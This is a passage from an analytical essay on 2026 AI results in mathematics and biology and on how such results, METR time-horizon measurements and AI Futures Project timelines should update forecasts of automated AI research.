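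An internal Claude model built an operator that has no such slice. AlphaEvolve also builds objects, but no program could test this operator against every slice, because there are infinitely many, so the model had to prove that it worked. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version passed three separate checking programs.

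DeepMind also used something other than its own AlphaEvolve for its December result in number theory. The Radar Digital article *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) credits the result to a team of agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly the usual factorisation into primes fails in other number systems. The agents may well compare and select ideas, but the article doesn't describe an evolving population of programs.

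### Mathematics is unusually easy to check

These results show that a model doesn't need a graded score to make a discovery. But a proof is much easier to check than most research.

One of the October papers proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. Leech and colleagues point out that its Lean statement is only nine lines long. A mathematician can read those nine lines, let a computer check the proof, and trust the result without following the argument. Nobody can write a similarly short, checkable statement that settles whether an AI model is safe, or whether an idea for training one is worth a month of computing time.

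Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to check that this is the statement they care about, as the mathematician Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For the invariant subspace problem, this meant checking that the code described a Hilbert space. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces, so another would have been much less interesting.

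A checked proof can also leave people without an explanation. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Independent mathematicians had verified the code by the next day, so they knew the hypothesis was true but could not yet explain why.

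It isn't clear how much the models depended on proof checkers. People graded the 2025 Olympiad proofs, and the August arguments came before their Lean versions. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues analysed them. But companies may have used Lean to reward correct proofs during training, and they haven't disclosed enough to rule this out.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, discussed OpenAI's new system in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He thought it might be a step towards artificial general intelligence, or might just be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, but that doesn't answer his objection about training.

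### A discovery in DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology, where checking results takes much longer. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Anyone with the databases can confirm that the DNA sequences exist, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was still unknown in early October.

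CNN's October article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports a dispute over the origin of the idea. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

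Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If that is true, two groups may have reached the same finding independently. That would be good evidence that the agents can do useful biology, though on a problem that people could also solve.

If Mestre is right, people chose where to search and the agents did most of the searching, much as with AlphaEvolve. The public evidence doesn't settle this. A full record of the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents would help a lot, as the prompts for the other October proofs would in mathematics.

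For now, the CRISPR-like system is much weaker evidence than the mathematical results. A mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing who had the idea, but both the origin and the biological importance of the CRISPR-like system's discovery are uncertain.

### Which expectations held?

In early 2025 Dwarkesh Patel and Cole Wyeth said that language models had discovered nothing important. Wyeth was willing to count a proof of any real open conjecture as an important discovery, and language models produced hundreds of such proofs in 2026. AlphaEvolve had already led him to change his mind by then, which improved his forecast.

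His reasoning was partly right too. He had taken AlphaEvolve as a sign that running models for longer could produce discoveries. The 88 hours spent on Navier–Stokes and PSI's three-day run fit this, but most of the October results needed far less computing. Better models probably mattered more than longer runs.

Abram Demski was also right that language models could have new insights, but he relied on an experiment in which a model combined scattered information, not on evolutionary search. That experiment is closer than evolutionary search to the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which combined several lines of earlier work.

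Erik Brynjolfsson's 2023 prediction of "a new age of scientific discovery" now looks right for mathematics, though it is too early to judge for science as a whole. FunSearch couldn't prove theorems, so it gave him little reason to expect the proofs of 2026. Jason Wei's worry that search might make reinforcement learning less important looks mistaken so far. Reinforcement learning produced the 2025 Olympiad result, although OpenAI has revealed little about how it trained the later models.

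Most of the sceptics were right about AlphaEvolve. Nothing in 2026 contradicts the doubts of Simon Frieder, or of Georgiev and colleagues, about its range. But it would have been a mistake to treat the limits of this one method as the limits of language models.

Even in mid-2026, people could easily underestimate the reasoning models. Willison quotes a June article in IEEE Spectrum about Terence Tao, who imagined large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. By October, OpenAI's model was solving open problems from a single prompt.

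Some of the model's ideas were very unusual. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages her husband published (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*), she complained that the paper was almost impossible to read, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Other results used more familiar ideas. Leech and colleagues describe the 199-page paper's main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

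One participant in the 2025 LessWrong discussion warned that dismissing partial contributions would make later progress look sudden. The 2026 proofs did seem sudden to many people, but there had been a clear progression from the Olympiad in 2025 to the First Proof problems in February 2026, the unit-distance result in May and the ten open problems in August. A forecaster who followed only AlphaEvolve's records would have missed most of these steps.

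After the 2025 Olympiad, Marcus asked whether success in mathematics would transfer to other sciences. There was already some evidence of generality. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. But that contest scores programs automatically, and laboratory science has not yet produced a result as clear as the proofs. In November 2026, Aaronson thought a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, was not far off, and he hoped the upheaval would stay within hard mathematics.

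## How much should one such result move a forecast?

Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster saw a 20% chance of AI doing all AI research within ten years. Then DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. How far the forecast should move depends on two probabilities: that of seeing such a result if automated research is coming within ten years, and that of seeing it if it isn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new forecast:

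new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The numbers here are illustrative. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the result had a probability of 0.9 with automated research on the way and 0.6 without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the forecast to 27%. If the probability without automated research were 0.1 instead, the ratio would be 9, which would raise the odds to 2.25 and the forecast to 69%.

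The dispute over AlphaEvolve is mostly about how probable such a result would be if automated research were still far off. Someone who thinks that a good search with a good evaluator would set records anyway will put that probability close to 0.9 and hardly change their forecast. Cole Wyeth had assumed that DeepMind was already trying this and failing, so he considered the result improbable, and it changed his mind.

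The second number also depends on how specifically the result is described. FunSearch had set a record in 2023, so another record from a language model was likely by 2025, whether or not AI would go on to automate research. It was less likely that a single system would set records on about a fifth of more than 50 problems and also speed up its owner's training runs.

A forecaster can check both numbers by asking what they would have concluded if nothing like AlphaEvolve had appeared. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the forecast should have fallen from 20% to 6%. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it should have fallen to 3%. Few people would have lowered it that far because of one missing system. Anyone who wouldn't have should use a first number below 0.9, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

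### Four corrections

A success is weaker evidence when failures go unpublished. Suppose a laboratory tries its system on 50 problems, and the chance of a record on each is 30% if automated research is near and 5% if it isn't. At least one record is almost certain if automated research is near, but still 92% likely if it isn't, so learning only that the system set a record gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If the laboratory reports all 50 results and ten are records, the ratio is about 300. If only two are records, that is strong evidence that automated research isn't near.

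DeepMind published an overall success rate for AlphaEvolve but, as Davis complained, named only the problems on which the system set a record. The larger gap is that nobody publishes a list of the research tools a company built and then dropped. Such a list would show how unusual AlphaEvolve was.

Another correction is to subtract the progress that the forecaster's trend already predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes her January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The best model at the time succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, managed about 12 hours. If task length doubles every six months, the trend alone would have given 6.7 hours, so only the increase from 6.7 to 12 hours was a surprise.

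In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research compared AI progress in 2025 with the earlier trend. The length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, up from a historical pace of about every 210 days. He concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before, with no very large jumps. AlphaEvolve's gains at Google also need to be compared with the earlier trend, as Wyeth noticed.

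Forecasters can also make the mistake of counting one system several times. AlphaEvolve appeared in a white paper, an announcement, a 67-problem study and a review of its first year. Someone who applied a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to three of these would go from 20% to 46%, but each report should change the forecast only by what it adds. Applying the ratio once, for the white paper, gives 27%. The 67-problem study did contain new successes, but the white paper had already made them likely. If their probability by then was 0.95 with automated research on the way and 0.85 without it, the study raises the forecast from 27% to about 30%.

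The same thing happened in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised it on 6 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) followed on 9 November, and on 10 November the AI Futures Project published a new forecast that drew on METR's assessment more than on any other source. Someone who read all three had seen mostly one piece of evidence.

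The last correction to the forecast is for earlier systems that did not generalise. DeepMind's AlphaTensor also set records in matrix multiplication, but according to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that it could not be extended to other problems. FunSearch was extended, but slowly. It had solved four problems when DeepMind announced it, and by 2025 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and his colleagues had applied it to two more classes of problem. Ellenberg told Davis that building a version mathematicians could use took "some serious work".

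AlphaTensor shows that a system with little wider use can set a record, which is a reason to raise the second number. AlphaEvolve's breadth is a good reason to worry less about this on scored problems, but not on open-ended research, which none of the three systems has done.

### What quantitative forecasts use instead

Most published forecasts rely on measurements that researchers can repeat for each new model. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's probability of success is roughly

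1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) called the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will take over coding. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since at that rate going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes about 15 months.

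The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only about four months of growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so a forecaster shouldn't treat every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress.

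A bigger problem for forecasts of open-ended research is that METR chose tasks that a program can check against clear criteria. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that real jobs are messier and that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. The time horizon is a far broader measure than AlphaEvolve's records, but it still depends on automated evaluators.

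METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new tests of AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

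Data from inside the companies point to a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours, not a week. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

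In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such data with horizons he estimated from general capability scores. For the same models at 80% reliability, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. However, his estimates depend on converting one measure to another, and he had little data from Anthropic.

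### Surveys and company-wide progress

Forecasters also ask how much faster AI makes researchers and engineers, and the estimates differ a lot. A METR study from February 2026 found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring.

METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR had also shown earlier that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Exaggerated answers may do less harm to a forecast of growth, since a constant exaggeration affects the level more than the trend.

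A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this, and METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's score on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

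This is much closer to the speed-up claim than a faster kernel is, because it covers all of a company's progress on well-specified tasks. But other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

### Where AlphaEvolve could enter a forecasting model

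The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines several of these measurements in its AI Futures Model. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when it will arrive in three ways, from time horizons, from the speed-up in coding and from AI companies' revenue.

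They also give a simpler version of the coding method with three inputs. Let *u* be the present speed-up, *U* the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give, and *d* the doubling time of *u* − 1. The Automated Coder then arrives after

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median values were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. That gives about 21 months, or May 2028. His median based on all the methods and his own judgement was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

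A result like AlphaEvolve could enter this calculation through *u*, because it saves engineers time. If it raised the speed-up from 2 to 2.1, the Automated Coder would arrive about three weeks sooner. If evidence showed that *d* was 3.5 months instead of 5, the Automated Coder would arrive about six months sooner. A single tool can shift the present level a little, but estimating the growth rate takes a series of measurements. Staff surveys of AI speed-up may already include the effect of AlphaEvolve at Google, so adding it separately could count it twice.

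The 1% saving in training time could also count in the full model as a tiny increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. AlphaEvolve provides less evidence about research taste, the model's other main input, because people chose its problems and wrote its evaluators. One such saving also provides little evidence about the returns parameter.

The project's response to the METR report is an example of a large update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of that much speed-up by November at under 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This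 is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

The forecasters' simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and they all now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo was previously the most bullish, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Filtering the runs is a way of applying Bayes' rule, and it shows why AlphaEvolve matters so little here. Nearly every run of such a model would be compatible with a 1% saving in 2025, so filtering on that result would remove very few. METR's figure removed almost all the runs, which makes it powerful evidence if it is right but leaves the forecast dependent on a few unusual runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

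A surprising measurement can also be mistaken. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up was 4% beforehand, and that METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report would then raise the chance to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust METR's estimate more than these numbers imply. The redactions make it hard for anyone else to estimate the chance of error.

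### Two camps that expected the same result

In July 2025, two months after AlphaEvolve was announced, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes two camps among participants with strong views. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas.

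New data may not settle the disagreement, because each side interprets it according to its own assumptions. The slow camp might point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, and the fast camp would answer that the models only need better software tools. If the fast camp pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, the slow camp might answer that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and assess, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

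The fast and slow camps both give AlphaEvolve a high probability, so its likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The fast camp sees the need for an evaluator as a gap that better tools will close. One workshop participant from an AI company had already used internal AI tools to make about a thousand environments for training future models. The slow camp would see those environments as a thousand more tasks of the kind it always expected AI to do first.

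Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could proceed. A system like AlphaEvolve could appear early in any of them, so the four differ mainly in what comes later.

| Model | What happens | Later evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and the gains compound | Overall progress keeps speeding up as people do less |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the returns are too low to compound | AI does most of the work, and progress still levels off |
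| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | The same few tasks keep taking up people's time |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People's tasks keep changing, but people stay central |

Workshop participants therefore wanted better indicators, such as whether AI can complete very long tasks, handle messy ones and learn new skills as it works. They also wanted tests for each level of research work, from engineering, through conducting experiments and having ideas, to setting a research direction. AlphaEvolve's work on kernels and circuits belongs to the lowest level, engineering. Full automation requires AI to set research directions, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence at that level may not arrive until shortly before full automation happens. They suggest watching how long AI takes to move from one level to the next.

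Other indicators would come from inside AI companies, such as how a company divides its research budget between staff, computing and AI agents, whether it stops hiring junior engineers, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how often AI would deserve to be first author of an improvement. Toner and colleagues rated three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: AI performance on long tasks, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions.

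Companies have since published some of this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. A November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers what agents cost relative to staff and how researchers divide their time. If OpenAI keeps reporting how researchers divide their time, that could help distinguish Amdahl's law from the expanding pie.

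### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The most useful evidence is a result that one camp expects and the other doesn't, and both camps should state their predictions beforehand. More records on scored problems no longer qualify. METR's task of designing tests is a better candidate, because there is no formula for a useful test but people who know the field can say whether they would use one. The slow camp would find it hard to explain if METR's staff began to adopt AI-designed tests regularly and no one had trained the models on the staff's verdicts.

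Models' performance on ordinary work could also help decide between the slow and fast camps. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six leading models, including the two best on Epoch AI's general capability index. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The slow camp's view becomes more likely if the next few generations keep improving on the index but still fall short at this work, while the fast camp's view becomes more likely if they meet the standard without special training.

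Demis Hassabis has proposed a more dramatic test. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Some of the ingredients existed by 1911, including special relativity and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but nobody had put them together. The model would have to find new concepts without a score to guide it, and physicists could still check its answer because they already know the theory. AlphaEvolve's records could also be checked, but they didn't require finding new concepts without a score.

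A success would move a forecast much further than a failure. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of succeeding if automated research is near, and a 2% chance if it isn't. A success would raise a 20% forecast to 79%, while a failure would lower it only to 15%. The model might fail for lack of data even if the method could produce great scientists, because there is far less text from before 1912 than today's models train on.

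The experimenters would also have to keep their own knowledge out of the test. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. So could a prompt that asks about gravity and Mercury, because much of Einstein's achievement was seeing that these belonged together. For the test to be fair, the model would also have to choose its own best theory, because a physicist who picked the right one out of a thousand would be supplying the judgement that the test should measure.

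General relativity is also a long way from AI research. In a closer version of the test, researchers would train a model on work published before 2017 and ask it to find a better design for language models. Hassabis doubted that a system like AlphaEvolve could have invented the Transformer, and this version would test whether a newer system could. There is much more text from before 2017 than from before 1912, so a failure would be more informative. Researchers could judge a success by training a small model with the new design, even if it looked nothing like a Transformer.
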